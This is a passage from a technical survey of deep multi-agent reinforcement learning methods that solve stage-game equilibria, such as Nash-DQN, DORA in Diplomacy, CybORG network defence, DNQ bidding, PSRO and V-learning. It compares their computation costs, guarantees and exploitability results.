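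Designers can restore a self-contained game by treating the players' shared beliefs about the hidden cards as the state. But those beliefs depend on the players' policies, and the network must learn values for probability distributions instead of particular cards.

Nash Q-Network takes a simpler approach. Its value network receives both agents' observations, and the solver finds an equilibrium of the resulting payoff table. Each policy network then learns to imitate its part of the equilibrium using only its own observation. Xie and colleagues present this separation as a way to deal with partial observability. It lets agents act on what they can see, but the same procedure fails in the coin game. Their experiments measured the trained defender's results against one fixed attacker, so they do not show how much performance was lost because the solver used information that the policies lacked.

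### The DNQ bidding study

In June 2026 the same four researchers published *DNQ* (Xie, Koh and colleagues, 2026), which directly measures how much computation the full payoff table takes during training. They trained agents to bid against one another over five turns. Each agent starts with a random whole-number budget. On each turn all agents bid at once, and the highest bidder wins 1 point and pays its bid out of its budget. Ties are broken at random.

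At every visited state, a network called the critic estimates the payoffs, a solver finds an equilibrium, and each agent's policy network learns to imitate it. The study compared two versions. The exact version estimates the payoffs of every joint action, lists all the pure equilibria, in which no agent randomises, and averages them. The pairwise version treats each pair of agents as playing a separate zero-sum game, solves those games, and averages each agent's strategies across its opponents.

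With three agents and up to 11 possible bids each, the exact version took about three times as long as the pairwise version over 300 epochs, or rounds of training. The gap was much larger with four agents and up to 16 possible bids, for which the study shows one representative run:

| | Exact | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic outputs per state** | 262,144 | 1,536 |
| **Epochs** | 87 | 200 |
| **Training time** | about 20 hours | about 40 minutes |
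| **Time per epoch** | about 14 minutes | about 12 seconds |
| **Critic error at start and end** | 0.41, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.10 |

Xie and colleagues report that the exact version takes roughly 30 times as long as the pairwise version in total. The pairwise version completed more than twice as many epochs in its time, so the exact version takes closer to 70 times as long per epoch.

The study reports only total training time, so it does not separate the time spent on the large network from the time spent solving for equilibria. Listing pure equilibria should not be very slow. With four agents, a program can do it by finding each agent's best bids in four tables of 65,536 numbers, which suits a GPU well. Slow software may therefore account for part of the 20 hours, and a faster implementation could narrow the gap.

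Learning the payoffs also seems to have been difficult. Exactly one of the four agents wins each turn, so a critic that always predicted 1/4 would have a mean squared error of 0.19. After 20 hours, the exact critic had only reached 0.13. The pairwise critic predicts 1, −1 or 0 for each pair, depending on which of the two agents won, if either. Always predicting 0 would give it an error of 0.50, and it reached 0.10. The errors are on different scales, but the pairwise critic improved far more on a constant guess. Random ties put a lower limit on both errors, so zero may have been out of reach.

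DNQ is also a limited test of Nash-Q because its critic fits only immediate rewards. The solver's payoffs therefore leave out future turns, and the method never uses an equilibrium value as a learning target. The run times show how long repeated solving takes, but the study provides no evidence about whether equilibrium targets would be stable.

The exact version also gives the policies no target in states where the estimated game has no pure equilibrium. This would not happen with correct immediate payoffs, because everyone bidding their whole budget is always an equilibrium. If the payoffs included future turns, bidders might need to randomise, and the exact version could not represent that.

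Leaving out the future also makes the results hard to interpret. The study measures critic error, training time, the share of the budget that agents spend, and how concentrated their policies are. Xie and colleagues treat high spending and concentrated policies as signs of effective bidding, and in the four-agent setting the pairwise agents did better on both. But money has no other use in a stage game that ignores later turns, so bidding everything is always a best response.

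The study does not report exploitability, which would show the weakness of such a policy. Suppose two agents each have a budget of 10 for five turns, and one always bids everything it has. The other can bid 0 on the first turn and lose, then win the remaining four by bidding 1 each time, because its opponent has nothing left. It wins four turns to one and spends 4 of its 10 units, while the losing agent spends its whole budget and has a perfectly concentrated policy.

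## Deep systems that solve a game at every visited state

DNQ's bidding agents learned only immediate payoffs, but several other deep systems learn long-run values and still solve a game at every state they visit. They keep the computation manageable by simplifying the problem. Some handle only two players with opposed interests. Others fix the form of the value function so that the equilibrium can be found without search, or solve games over a few dozen actions chosen from an enormous number.

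### Nash-DQN for zero-sum games

Ding and colleagues combined minimax-Q's update with a deep Q-network. A single network Q(s, a, o; θ) outputs player 1's value for every pair of actions, where o is player 2's action, and player 2's values are the negatives. Training starts with an empty replay buffer and a target network with parameters θ⁻ copied from θ. The program then repeats these steps:

1. In state s, both players act at random with probability ε. Otherwise the solver finds an equilibrium of the game with payoffs Q(s, ·, ·; θ), and each player draws an action from its own equilibrium strategy.
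2. The program stores the transition (s, a, o, r, s') in the buffer.
3. It draws a random batch of stored transitions. For each one, the solver finds an equilibrium (μ, ν) of the game at s', using payoffs from the target network.
4. It sets the target to y = r + γ Σ_a Σ_o μ(a) ν(o) Q(s', a, o; θ⁻), or just y = r if the game ended.
5. It adjusts θ by gradient steps that reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a, o; θ) and y.
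6. At regular intervals, it copies θ to θ⁻.

The solver, a package called ECOS, runs once per step of play to choose actions and another 128 times to form targets for a batch of 128. Because Nash-DQN stores values and no policy, the trained agent still has to solve a game before every move, which Ding and colleagues list among the method's limitations.

The theory behind Nash-DQN applies only when values are stored in a table. If a table replaces the network, every batch contains all the data, and each update fits its targets exactly, Nash-DQN becomes a form of value iteration that estimates the game's rules from experience. A version of this algorithm that explores optimistically, by treating rarely tried actions as good, finds an approximate equilibrium in a polynomial number of steps. Nash-DQN explores at random, so it would lack this guarantee even with a table.

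Random exploration may also miss weaknesses in a policy. Ding and colleagues therefore tested a variant in which player 2 is an exploiter with its own network, Q̃. Player 1 still follows its equilibrium strategy μ, but player 2 chooses the action o that minimises Σ_a μ(a) Q̃(s, a, o). The exploiter's target is

r + γ min_o Σ_a μ(a) Q̃(s', a, o)

where μ is now player 1's equilibrium strategy at s'. The main network's update does not change.

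The game of Up and Down shows how this can help. Player 1 loses one point when playing Up against Right, but suppose the main network estimates a gain of one point. The solver then assigns Up a probability of 0.75 and predicts a value of 1.75, although this strategy earns only 0.25 against Right. In plain Nash-DQN, player 2 plays Right 62.5% of the time, so the misjudged pair occurs in 47% of plays. An exploiter with accurate values always plays Right, so the pair occurs in 75% of plays and the network corrects the error sooner.

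### How exploitable the policies were

Ding and colleagues tested both versions on two randomly generated games, five Atari games and SlimeVolley, a simple volleyball video game. One random game had three states, three actions per player and three steps, and the other had six of each. To save computing time, they had the Atari agents read the console's memory instead of the screen, and they stopped all six video games after 300 steps.

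The researchers froze each policy after 50,000 training episodes and trained a new DQN opponent to beat it, much as Littman had done with the soccer challengers. The table shows how much more this opponent earned than the value of the game, so lower is better. In self-play, each agent learns to beat the other's latest policy. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) trains against an average of the opponent's past behaviour, and policy-space response oracles (PSRO) trains against a mixture of saved policies.

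| Game | Self-play | NFSP | PSRO | Nash-DQN | Nash-DQN with exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random, 3 states** | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| **Random, 6 states** | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| **SlimeVolley** | 0.00 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| **Boxing** | 68.89 | 27.63 | 85.20 | −74.57 | 36.92 |
| **Double Dunk** | 5.75 | 2.61 | 6.95 | −0.25 | 1.76 |
| **Pong** | 4.84 | 3.59 | 5.02 | −1.72 | 0.43 |
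| **Tennis** | 4.35 | 3.11 | 3.48 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| **Surround** | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 1.03 | 1.33 |

In the smaller random game, the gap between Nash-DQN and PSRO was within the noise of 1,000 test episodes. In the larger one, Nash-DQN did clearly better than the older methods. It also did best in every video game except SlimeVolley, where most methods were hard to exploit. Training against an exploiter did not help much overall, and in five of the six video games it made the policy easier to beat.

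The negative numbers indicate that the test may make a strong policy look less exploitable than it is. The video games are symmetric, so an opponent could get at least 0 on average by copying the policy it faces. In Boxing, the new opponent lost by about 75 points, so it was far from a best response. A new opponent that loses almost every exchange has little reward to learn from. When Ding and colleagues trained some of the opponents five times longer, most of the Nash-DQN policies remained hard to beat, but the one for Double Dunk did not.

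The weak opponent is less of a problem for comparing methods, because they all faced the same test. In Boxing, self-play sometimes produced an agent that hid in a corner. Its training partner never learned to reach it there, but the new opponent did and then won easily. Nash-DQN's agents approached and fought. However, the methods trained for equal numbers of episodes, so the comparison doesn't account for the extra computing time Nash-DQN needs to solve games.

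*Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) combines a deep version of minimax-Q with successive over-relaxation, a technique for speeding up iterative methods. The convergence result it relies on requires the learner to keep visiting every state-action pair, as in ordinary Q-learning.

### A value function with the equilibrium built in

A different method, also called Nash-DQN, is three years older and needs no solver. Casgrain, Ning and Jaimungal (2019), in *Deep Q-Learning for Nash Equilibria*, wanted to handle general-sum games with many agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as how much of an asset to trade. They split each agent's joint-action value into two parts:

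Q_i(s, u) = V_i(s) + A_i(s, u)

Here u is the joint action, V_i is the value at equilibrium, and A_i, the advantage, is how much better or worse u is than the equilibrium for agent i. The method assumes that A_i is a quadratic function of the actions. With two agents who each choose one number, let d_1 = u_1 − μ_1(s) and d_2 = u_2 − μ_2(s) be their distances from a reference point μ(s). Agent 1's advantage is then

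A_1 = −p d_1² − 2c d_1 d_2 − e d_2² + h d_2

A network outputs μ, p, c, e and h for each state, with p forced to be positive. If agent 2 plays μ_2, then d_2 = 0 and only −p d_1² is left in agent 1's advantage, so agent 1 does best by playing μ_1. The same holds for agent 2, so μ is an equilibrium whatever the network outputs. Both advantages are 0 at μ, so the target for agent i is r_i + γV_i(s'). Computing it takes one pass through a network, however many agents there are.

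The quadratic form restricts the games that the network can represent. Each agent always has a single best action, so the method can't learn to randomise, as Littman's soccer players must. It also can't represent a game like Chicken, which has two separate equilibria that favour different drivers. A quadratic can represent only one of them, and the method has no rule for determining which one it will learn.

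Casgrain and colleagues tested Nash-DQN on a simulated market in which five identical traders buy and sell one asset at ten decision points over five hours. Everyone's trades move the price. They compared it with fictitious play, in which they trained a deep network at each round to respond to the other traders' strategies. The two methods produced nearly the same policies, but each round of fictitious play took about as much computation as all of Nash-DQN's training. When one trader switched to the other method's policy, its average reward did not change detectably.

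This agreement is encouraging, but nobody trained a new trader to beat either policy, so it does not show how exploitable the policies are. The market also suits the method because trading costs rise with the square of the trading rate, but the researchers still had to add a penalty on the linear term, h in the formula above, to get accurate policies. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Gas Offset Credit Markets* (2025) has since used the method to estimate equilibria in a market for emissions credits.

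### DORA and the board game Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. On each turn, all players secretly write orders for each of their units, and the orders take effect at the same time. A player may have up to 17 units with about 26 legal orders each, so the number of possible actions on a turn is often more than 10^20, which is too many for any network to output a value for each.

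*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration), which plays "no-press" Diplomacy, the version in which players can't talk to each other. DORA avoids joint-action values because Diplomacy's rules are known and deterministic, and its rewards depend only on the position reached. A program can therefore compute the position s' that follows from a joint action, and a network only has to estimate V(s'). The Atari version of Nash-DQN can't do this because it has to learn without access to the games' rules.

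In the two-player variant, DORA handles each position as follows:

1. A proposal network samples 250 actions for each player, and the program keeps the 50 that the network considers most likely.
2. The program simulates all 2,500 pairs of these actions and evaluates the resulting positions with the value network. This gives the payoffs of a 50-by-50 game.
3. An approximate solver, regret matching, finds strategies for that game.
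4. A search step called double oracle looks for better actions outside the 50 and adds any it finds, after which the program solves the game again.
5. Each player usually acts according to its strategy and sometimes tries a random candidate.
6. The value of the solved game becomes a training target for V(s), and the strategies become targets for the proposal network.

The proposal network thus learns to suggest the actions that the solver used, which improves the list of candidates in later games.

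### Regret matching

Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, simulates many rounds of the small game. Each player keeps a running total, called the regret, of how much more each action would have earned than the player's current mix. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses among all its actions with equal probability. DORA runs 256 rounds and gives later rounds more weight.

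In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, and the guaranteed bound on the error halves when the number of rounds quadruples. In other games, the average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but the players' separate average strategies need not form a Nash equilibrium.

In Chicken, the first random draw can decide the result. Each driver starts with even odds of swerving or staying on course. Suppose driver 1 swerves and driver 2 stays. Driver 1 earns 2 by swerving, and would earn 0 by staying and 1 on average from the even mix. Its regrets are therefore 1 for swerving and −1 for staying, so it swerves in the next round. Driver 2's regrets are −0.5 for swerving and 0.5 for staying, so it stays. Neither driver has a reason to change in later rounds, and they remain at TR. If driver 1 had stayed and driver 2 had swerved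 in the first round, they would have settled at BL.

### Double oracle

A solver can only choose actions on its list. Double oracle, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003, deals with this by growing the list. It solves a game with a few actions, finds each player's best response among all possible actions, adds those responses and solves again. It stops when no new action would improve on the current solution.

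In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only rock. The best response is paper, so both add it. With rock and paper available, both play paper, so they add scissors. The solution of the full game is to play each action a third of the time. The method needs every action here, but in many large games it needs only a small fraction of them.

Diplomacy has too many actions to check them all for a best response, so DORA checks a pool of 1,000. It builds the pool by taking a strong action, choosing a place on the map and giving new random orders to the units near that place. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a game in which a human opponent had more than four million legal actions, only two of which would dislodge an advanced enemy army. An early version of the agent never considered those two and overrated its position. A pool of 1,000 random actions would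 almost certainly have included neither.

The researchers measured the effect of double oracle in the two-player variant with Elo ratings. Training without it gave a rating of 927. Adding it raised the rating to 956 with a random pool and to 1,023 with local changes. The 1,023 version has an expected score of about 63% against the version trained without double oracle. Replacing an older network design with a transformer, and using separate networks for values and proposals, had a larger effect, raising the rating from 898 to 1,123 with about half as many parameters.

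### Keeping the solver out of the gradient step

DORA solves games only in its data workers, separate programs that play against themselves using slightly outdated copies of the networks. The workers send each position and its finished targets to a replay buffer. The training programs draw batches of 1,024 positions from the buffer and take ordinary gradient steps.

This arrangement lets DORA solve a position once and train on it about six times, whereas Nash-DQN solves a game each time it draws a transition. A slow solver therefore reduces the supply of new data but does not delay individual updates. However, the targets in the buffer are somewhat out of date because older networks produced them.

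Training the two-player agent took 192 Nvidia V100 GPUs about a week, or roughly 32,000 GPU-hours. Four of the GPUs did the training itself, and the other 188 generated data. Most of that effort went into computing payoffs. Once the program has evaluated the 2,500 positions, it can run any number of rounds of regret matching on the stored numbers. Searching for one new action can take another 8,000 evaluations, because the program tests 1,000 actions against the opponent's eight most likely ones.

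### Superhuman but exploitable

The two-player variant, France against Austria, uses the same map and rules. DORA learned it without any human games, then played 26 games against five leading players, including the one ranked first on a popular Diplomacy website. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side. Bakhtin and colleagues corrected for luck by comparing the action DORA sampled on each turn with the average of those it could have sampled. The corrected score was 78% overall, still well above the humans' level.

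DORA was nevertheless far from an equilibrium. The researchers froze it and trained a copy of its networks further to beat it, using regret matching for the copy only. The copy won 90.5% of its games. Letting DORA search for extra actions during play reduced this to 85.8%. An older training method, which treated DORA as part of the environment, produced an opponent that won only 77%. This is further evidence that an attempt to exploit an agent may fail mainly because the attacker is weak.

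The result is consistent with the theory. Bakhtin and colleagues proved that their update converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but the proof assumes exact tables and solves that include every legal action, and DORA satisfies neither assumption. Beating the best humans also doesn't require an unexploitable strategy, since humans make mistakes too.

### Seven players and incompatible conventions

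With seven players, 50 candidates each would give about 780 billion joint actions, so DORA estimates payoffs from random samples. It must also handle equilibrium selection, because players need to form temporary alliances. For example, one unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. Two allies may do equally well whichever of them attacks, as long as they agree.

The test placed one agent among six copies of another. If the agents were equally good and compatible, the single agent would score about 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program, uses networks trained on human games. The "human-start" agent used DORA's value updates but began with networks trained on human games and kept its human-like proposals during training.

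| Single agent | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-start agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SearchBot** | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| **DORA** | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| **Human-start** | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA does badly among human-like agents, and such agents do even worse among DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that DORA had learned a strong way of playing that differs from human conventions. Results with a second DORA, trained from a different random start, support this. One copy of the first scored 7.5% among six of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% among six of the first. Both did badly as the outsider, as expected if they had settled on different equilibria. If one had simply been stronger, it should have done well against the other.

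The human-start agent shows that good initial networks can guide training towards a more useful equilibrium, but its advantage shrank with more self-play. Its score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 28.4% after 300,000. Equilibrium solving at first made the agent much stronger than SearchBot, but then seems to have moved it away from strategies that work with human-like players.

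### The Nash Q-Network for network defence

Xie and colleagues applied equilibrium solving to CybORG, a simulator in which a defender tries to stop an attacker from spreading through a computer network. Their 2025 system, the Nash Q-Network, alternates between evaluating its current policies and moving them towards stage-game equilibria. Its value targets come from the current policies, and the solver only helps to train those policies, so the system lacks the defining feature of Nash-Q, which is computing value targets from stage-game equilibria. Filar and Tolwinski's similar method for zero-sum games can loop forever even with exact tables.

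A trained agent needs no solver to act, because each side has its own policy network. Xie and colleagues trained both sides for 1,000 epochs, then tested the defender against B-line, a fixed attacker that follows an aggressive plan. In 1,000-step episodes, the defender's average reward levelled off at about −5,663 (standard deviation 4,350), where zero would mean no damage. They say that the defender outperforms a heuristic baseline but report no scores for any other defender, so it is hard to tell whether −5,663 is good.

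The attacks succeeded about 107 times per episode on average. The paper describes this as a sign of the defender's growing offensive strength, but by its own definition the number counts the attacker's successes. The study also did not train a new attacker against the finished defender, a test that Ding and colleagues and Bakhtin and colleagues ran on their agents. Its claim that the defence is robust to many kinds of attack therefore remains untested.

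### The systems compared

The table includes Xie and colleagues' DNQ, the newest of these systems. None of the guarantees covers training with a neural network.

| System | Players | Payoffs | Actions per solve | Solver | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash-DQN** (Ding and colleagues) | 2 | Zero-sum | All, at most 18 per player | Linear program (ECOS) | For a related method with tables and optimistic exploration |
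| **Nash-DQN** (Casgrain and colleagues) | 5 in the test | General-sum | Continuous | None needed | Exact equilibrium of the fitted quadratic game, but no proof that training converges |
| **DORA**, two-player | 2 | Zero-sum | 50 per player, plus a few added | Regret matching | With exact tables and all legal actions |
| **DORA**, seven-player | 7 | Zero-sum | 50 per player, plus a few added | Regret matching on sampled payoffs | None |
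| **Nash Q-Network** | 2 | Zero-sum | All | Not named | None |
| **DNQ**, exact | 2 to 4 | One winner per turn | All, up to 16 per player | Listing of pure equilibria | None |
| **DNQ**, pairwise | 3 or 4 | Treated as zero-sum pairs | All, up to 16 per player | Separate solve for each pair | None |

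## Ways to make the computation cheaper, rarer or unnecessary

The deep systems that solve stage games during training limit the computation by restricting the game. Other methods change how the computation is done or avoid it. Equilibrium transfer and neural solvers aim to reduce the computation each solve needs, policy-space response oracles solve a game only once per round of training, and V-learning and decentralised Q-learning never solve one.

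### Reusing the last equilibrium

A tabular learner changes the values of one joint action at a time, so the stage game in a state is almost the same from one visit to the next. Hu, Gao and An (2015), in *Accelerating Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Equilibrium Transfer*, measured how often the equilibrium also stays almost the same by running Nash-Q and four versions of correlated-Q on Hu and Wellman's grid games and comparing the equilibria from successive visits to a state. In most of the sampled states, between 20% and 90% of successive equilibria were nearly identical. When the agents explored entirely at random, and so visited all states about equally often, the share was above 70% in every sampled state.

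Equilibrium transfer stores the last equilibrium computed in each state. On the next visit, the learner calculates the transfer loss, which is the most that any agent could gain by deviating from the stored equilibrium in the current stage game. If the loss is no more than a threshold τ, the learner keeps the stored equilibrium; otherwise it solves the game again. Calculating the loss requires only weighted averages of table entries, so it takes much less computation than solving the game.

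Suppose the stage game is Chicken, the stored equilibrium is BL, and an update raises driver 1's payoff at TL from 6 to 6.1. Driver 1 still prefers the 7 it gets at BL, so the transfer loss is 0. If the stored equilibrium is the mixed one, the same update makes swerving slightly better than staying on course, so driver 1 could gain 0.022 by always swerving. That exceeds the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers used in the grid games, so the learner would have to solve for an equilibrium again. Mixed equilibria are more sensitive because they depend on exact ties between expected payoffs.

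Hu and colleagues proved that in Nash-Q with transfer, if two sets of tables differ by at most δ, their targets differ by at most γδ + 2γτ. Without the second term, this is the usual contraction. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, the errors can settle at up to 2γτ/(1 − γ) = 0.18, which is small in a game where reaching the goal gives a reward of 100. If τ shrinks to zero during training, the learner converges to the correct values. But the proof assumes that every stage game has a saddle point and that a reused equilibrium never gives any agent a higher payoff than the saddle point does. Foe-Q already handles such games without a Nash solver.

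Transfer cut Nash-Q's time to convergence by 96.4% in the first grid game and 87.7% in the second, and every version of correlated-Q saved more than 90%. In a game where a defender tries to block an attacker from reaching a wall, minimax-Q's time fell from 25.46 seconds to 0.74, a saving of 97.1%. These were complete reinforcement learning runs, but all of them stored Q-values in tables.

Transfer also improved some of the policies. In the grid games, all four correlated-Q variants came close to the best possible reward with transfer, while without it their rewards were unstable and mostly lower. Hu and colleagues suggest that a solver may return different equilibria for the same payoffs, and that reusing the old one stops the switching. In the earlier game, where TL gives payoffs of (2, 1) and BR gives (1, 2 + δ), TL remains an equilibrium as δ crosses zero. A learner that has stored TL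 therefore keeps it, and player 1's value doesn't drop from 2 to 1. However, chance events early in training can then decide which equilibrium the agents keep, whatever selection rule the designer chose. Transfer also doesn't help in the keep-or-send game, which requires a randomised policy. A solver that always returns a single action there never produces that policy, so the learner never has it to store.

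The savings shrink as the number of agents grows, because the equilibrium is recomputed whenever any one agent could gain enough by deviating. In a gambling game with a 20-minute limit, Nash-Q converged with up to three agents without transfer and up to nine with it. In another game, with up to five agents on a line of cells, the running time grew exponentially with the number of agents, whether or not transfer was used.

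A neural network would make equilibria harder to reuse, because one gradient step can change every payoff in every state. The program would also have to store an equilibrium for each transition in its replay buffer. A graphics processor would be well suited to checking the stored equilibria, since computing the transfer loss in a two-player game takes only a few matrix multiplications. But the check needs the full payoff table, so transfer does not reduce the table's size.

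### Networks that output equilibria

A network can learn to map a payoff table to an equilibrium in one pass, which moves most of the cost to training the solver beforehand. Marris and colleagues trained theirs without any solved examples. For a coarse correlated equilibrium, the network outputs a non-negative weight w_i(b) for each action b of each player i. A formula then turns the weights into a distribution over joint actions:

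σ(a) ∝ exp( − Σ_i Σ_b w_i(b) g_i(b, a) )

Here g_i(b, a) is what player i would gain by switching to b when the joint action is a. A positive weight on b makes a joint action less likely if switching to b would benefit the player and more likely if it would hurt them. Training minimises a function of the payoffs and weights, and the minimum gives the equilibrium with the highest entropy.

In Chicken, the correct weights are 0.139 on swerving and 0 on staying on course, for both drivers. Both drivers then swerve with probability 0.258, exactly one swerves with probability 0.593, and they crash with probability 0.148. Each driver's expected payoff is 4.22, compared with 4.67 in the mixed Nash equilibrium and 5.25 in the best correlated equilibrium. Marris and colleagues acknowledge that maximum entropy leads to equilibria with low payoffs. They can also train the network to favour equilibria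 with a high total payoff.

The batch timings for 320 million games showed that the network is fast, and its answers are also close to equilibrium. Marris and colleagues scaled payoffs to a variance of 1. With 8 actions per player, two players could together gain 0.016 on average by deviating from the network's answer, compared with 1.00 if all joint actions were equally likely. With 64 actions per player, the figures were 0.029 and 0.59.

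Even errors of this size can build up when a learner uses the answers as targets. In a zero-sum game, a combined gain of 0.016 means the value can be wrong by as much as 0.016. When γ = 0.99, this could put the joint-action values about 1.6 away from the correct ones, which is more than the standard deviation of the payoffs.

A network can also fail on games with a different number of actions from those it was trained on. One trained only on 8-by-8 games found exact coarse correlated equilibria in larger games, but often not the one it was supposed to select. In 4-by-4 games, the players could gain 4.44 by deviating from its solution, four times as much as if all joint actions were equally likely. A learner whose agents have different numbers of legal actions in different states would need a solver trained on a mixture of sizes, which Marris and colleagues left to future work. They proposed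 using their solver inside Nash-Q and correlated-Q, but tested it only on separate one-shot games.

*NfgTransformer* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) uses a more flexible design. The network gives every action a list of numbers, initially all zero, and refines the lists in up to eight rounds. Each round updates an action's list using the payoffs of every joint action that contains it and the lists of the other actions. The network then converts the lists into independent probabilities for each player. Training minimises the most that any player could gain by deviating. The table shows this gain for the largest version of the network, the earlier design by Marris and colleagues, and a plain network. Payoffs again have a typical size of 1.

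| Random games | NfgTransformer | Earlier design | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 players, 16 actions each** | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.391 |
| **2 players, 64 actions each** | 0.050 | 0.164 | 0.325 |
| **3 players, 8 actions each** | 0.041 | 0.148 | 0.174 |
| **3 players, 16 actions each** | 0.030 | 0.114 | 0.138 |

The numbers in the last row are low partly because the game is large. If all three players choose among their 16 actions with equal probability, each action's payoff averages over 256 combinations of the others' actions, so the best deviation gains only about 0.14. The plain network is therefore no better than random play, and the earlier design is only slightly better. NfgTransformer reduces the gain from deviating by about four-fifths.

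NfgTransformer can also fill in missing payoffs, which would be useful to a learner that has tried only some joint actions. In a family of two-player games with a simple hidden structure, it predicted the missing payoffs almost perfectly from 10% of the payoff table. In a game without such structure, one joint action's payoff provides no evidence about another's, so no network could do this.

A network's output changes continuously with the payoffs, so where an exact solver would jump from one equilibrium to another, the network passes quickly through the answers in between. These can be correct for correlated equilibria, because any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, but they may be wrong for Nash equilibria. If the two friends who want to meet each choose independently between the café and the park with equal probability, the first expects 0.75 but could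 get 1 by always going to the café. The targets would change more smoothly, but the network would be least accurate where the choice of equilibrium matters most.

Liu and colleagues write that reviving Nash-Q and its relatives in deep reinforcement learning has been "challenging, if not impossible", because these methods need to solve for an equilibrium between gradient updates. Their experiments cover only one-shot games, so they do not show whether a faster solver is enough to make these methods work in deep reinforcement learning.

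### Learning where to start and which solver to use

Sun and colleagues keep the iterative solvers but train a network to propose starting strategies and a controller to choose among seven solving methods after every ten payoff evaluations. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the two players could together gain about 0.30 to 0.35 by deviating from the basic version's starting strategies. Further training reduced this gap to 0.026 in 3-by-3 games, 0.060 in 4-by-4 games and 0.075 in 5-by-5 games. The complete system's average gap over 200 evaluations was 44%, 27% and 33% lower, respectively, than with the basic start and a single fixed method.

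These savings are in payoff evaluations, not time. The 20 decisions in a full run take about 4.6 milliseconds (0.23 each), about three times as long as the ECOS package needs to solve a six-action zero-sum game. A version without the improved start took between 2% less and 18% more time than the fixed method when solving games one at a time, and 1.6 to 1.9 times as long in batches of 64. Sun and colleagues estimate that the complete system saves time only if one evaluation takes at least 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds. Once a Q-learner has a 5-by-5 payoff table in memory, an evaluation takes far less than that.

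The controller's objective is also not quite suited to learning, because it minimises the average gap during the solve, while a learning target uses only the final answer. A version trained on games with up to 100 actions per player had a lower average gap than the extragradient method, but in games with 100 actions per player it brought the gap below 0.01 in only 16% of cases, compared with 49% for extragradient. All these tests used separate one-shot games, outside any reinforcement learning loop.

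### Solving once per round of training

Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in 2017. PSRO extends the double oracle method from single actions to whole policies. Each player starts with one policy, and the program repeats four steps:

1. It plays the saved policies against one another to estimate the average return of every combination.
2. It treats these returns as the payoffs of a one-shot game, in which choosing an action means choosing a saved policy, and solves that game.
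3. For each player, ordinary reinforcement learning trains a new policy against the other players' equilibrium mixtures.
4. It adds the new policies to the saved ones.

PSRO keeps the other players' mixtures fixed while a new policy trains, so the learner faces a single-agent problem and its updates need no equilibrium solver. Suppose two players share 10 million gradient updates over 50 rounds. Each of the 100 new policies gets 100,000 updates, and PSRO solves 50 games, the last one 50-by-50. Solving a game for every sampled transition, with 32 transitions per update, would require 320 million solves. At 50 milliseconds each, PSRO's 50 solves would take 2.5 seconds in total, so a faster solver would hardly help.

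The computation moves to training and simulation. With 50 policies per player, there are 2,500 pairs to evaluate, and 1,000 matches per pair make 2.5 million matches. The payoff table also grows exponentially with the number of players, as before. Four players with 16 saved policies each have 65,536 combinations, as many as the joint actions of four agents with 16 actions each, and the program has to estimate each combination's payoffs by playing it.

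PSRO can also need many policies, because a player chooses one at the start and follows it throughout. Consider ten rounds of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If a player mixes equally between "always heads" and "always tails", the opponent can identify the policy from the first choice and win the other nine rounds. A safe mixture of deterministic policies must contain at least 2^10 = 1,024 of them, whereas a learner that solves stage games has to solve only ten 2-by-2 games. A single policy that randomises in every round would also be safe, but a player training against a fixed mixture has no reason to learn one, since some deterministic policy is always a best response.

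In Ding and colleagues' results, PSRO's policies were usually easier to exploit than Nash-DQN's, which gives some support to solving for an equilibrium in every state. But PSRO applies more widely, because it needs neither joint-action values nor a fully observed state. Its general-sum versions still have to select an equilibrium, but only once per round. In *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to players with different roles and partly conflicting interests. Their method converged in a set of games where they could check it with exact solvers, and they then used it in simulated physical control and capture-the-flag.

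### Replacing the solve with a small step

V-learning removes both the solver and the joint-action table. Chi Jin, Qinghua Liu, Yuanhao Wang and Tiancheng Yu introduced it in 2021 for games with a fixed number of steps H. At each step h, every agent keeps a value V_h(s) and a set of action probabilities for each state. After acting in s, receiving reward r and arriving in s', the agent

1. moves V_h(s) towards r + V_{h+1}(s'), plus a bonus for states it has rarely visited;
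2. gives r + V_{h+1}(s') to a no-regret learner for that state and step, which adjusts the action probabilities.

A V-learning agent never needs to see the other agents' actions or rewards. Four agents with 16 actions each store a total of 68 numbers per state and step, compared with 262,144 payoffs in the joint-action tables. DORA runs 256 rounds of regret matching at each position before it uses the result, whereas V-learning makes one small adjustment per visit and spreads the work over training.

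At the t-th visit to a state, the learning rate is (H + 1)/(H + t), which gives recent targets more weight than a plain average would. Early targets should count for less because they rely on poor estimates for later steps. But the values can't change too quickly, or the no-regret learners would face a different game at every visit.

In two-player zero-sum games, V-learning finds an approximate Nash equilibrium. D'Andrea and Light note that in general-sum games it can find correlated or coarse correlated equilibria. The agents cannot simply play their final probabilities, so they use shared random numbers to pick an earlier episode and copy the probabilities they had then. They pick again as play continues, and the resulting policy is therefore not stationary.

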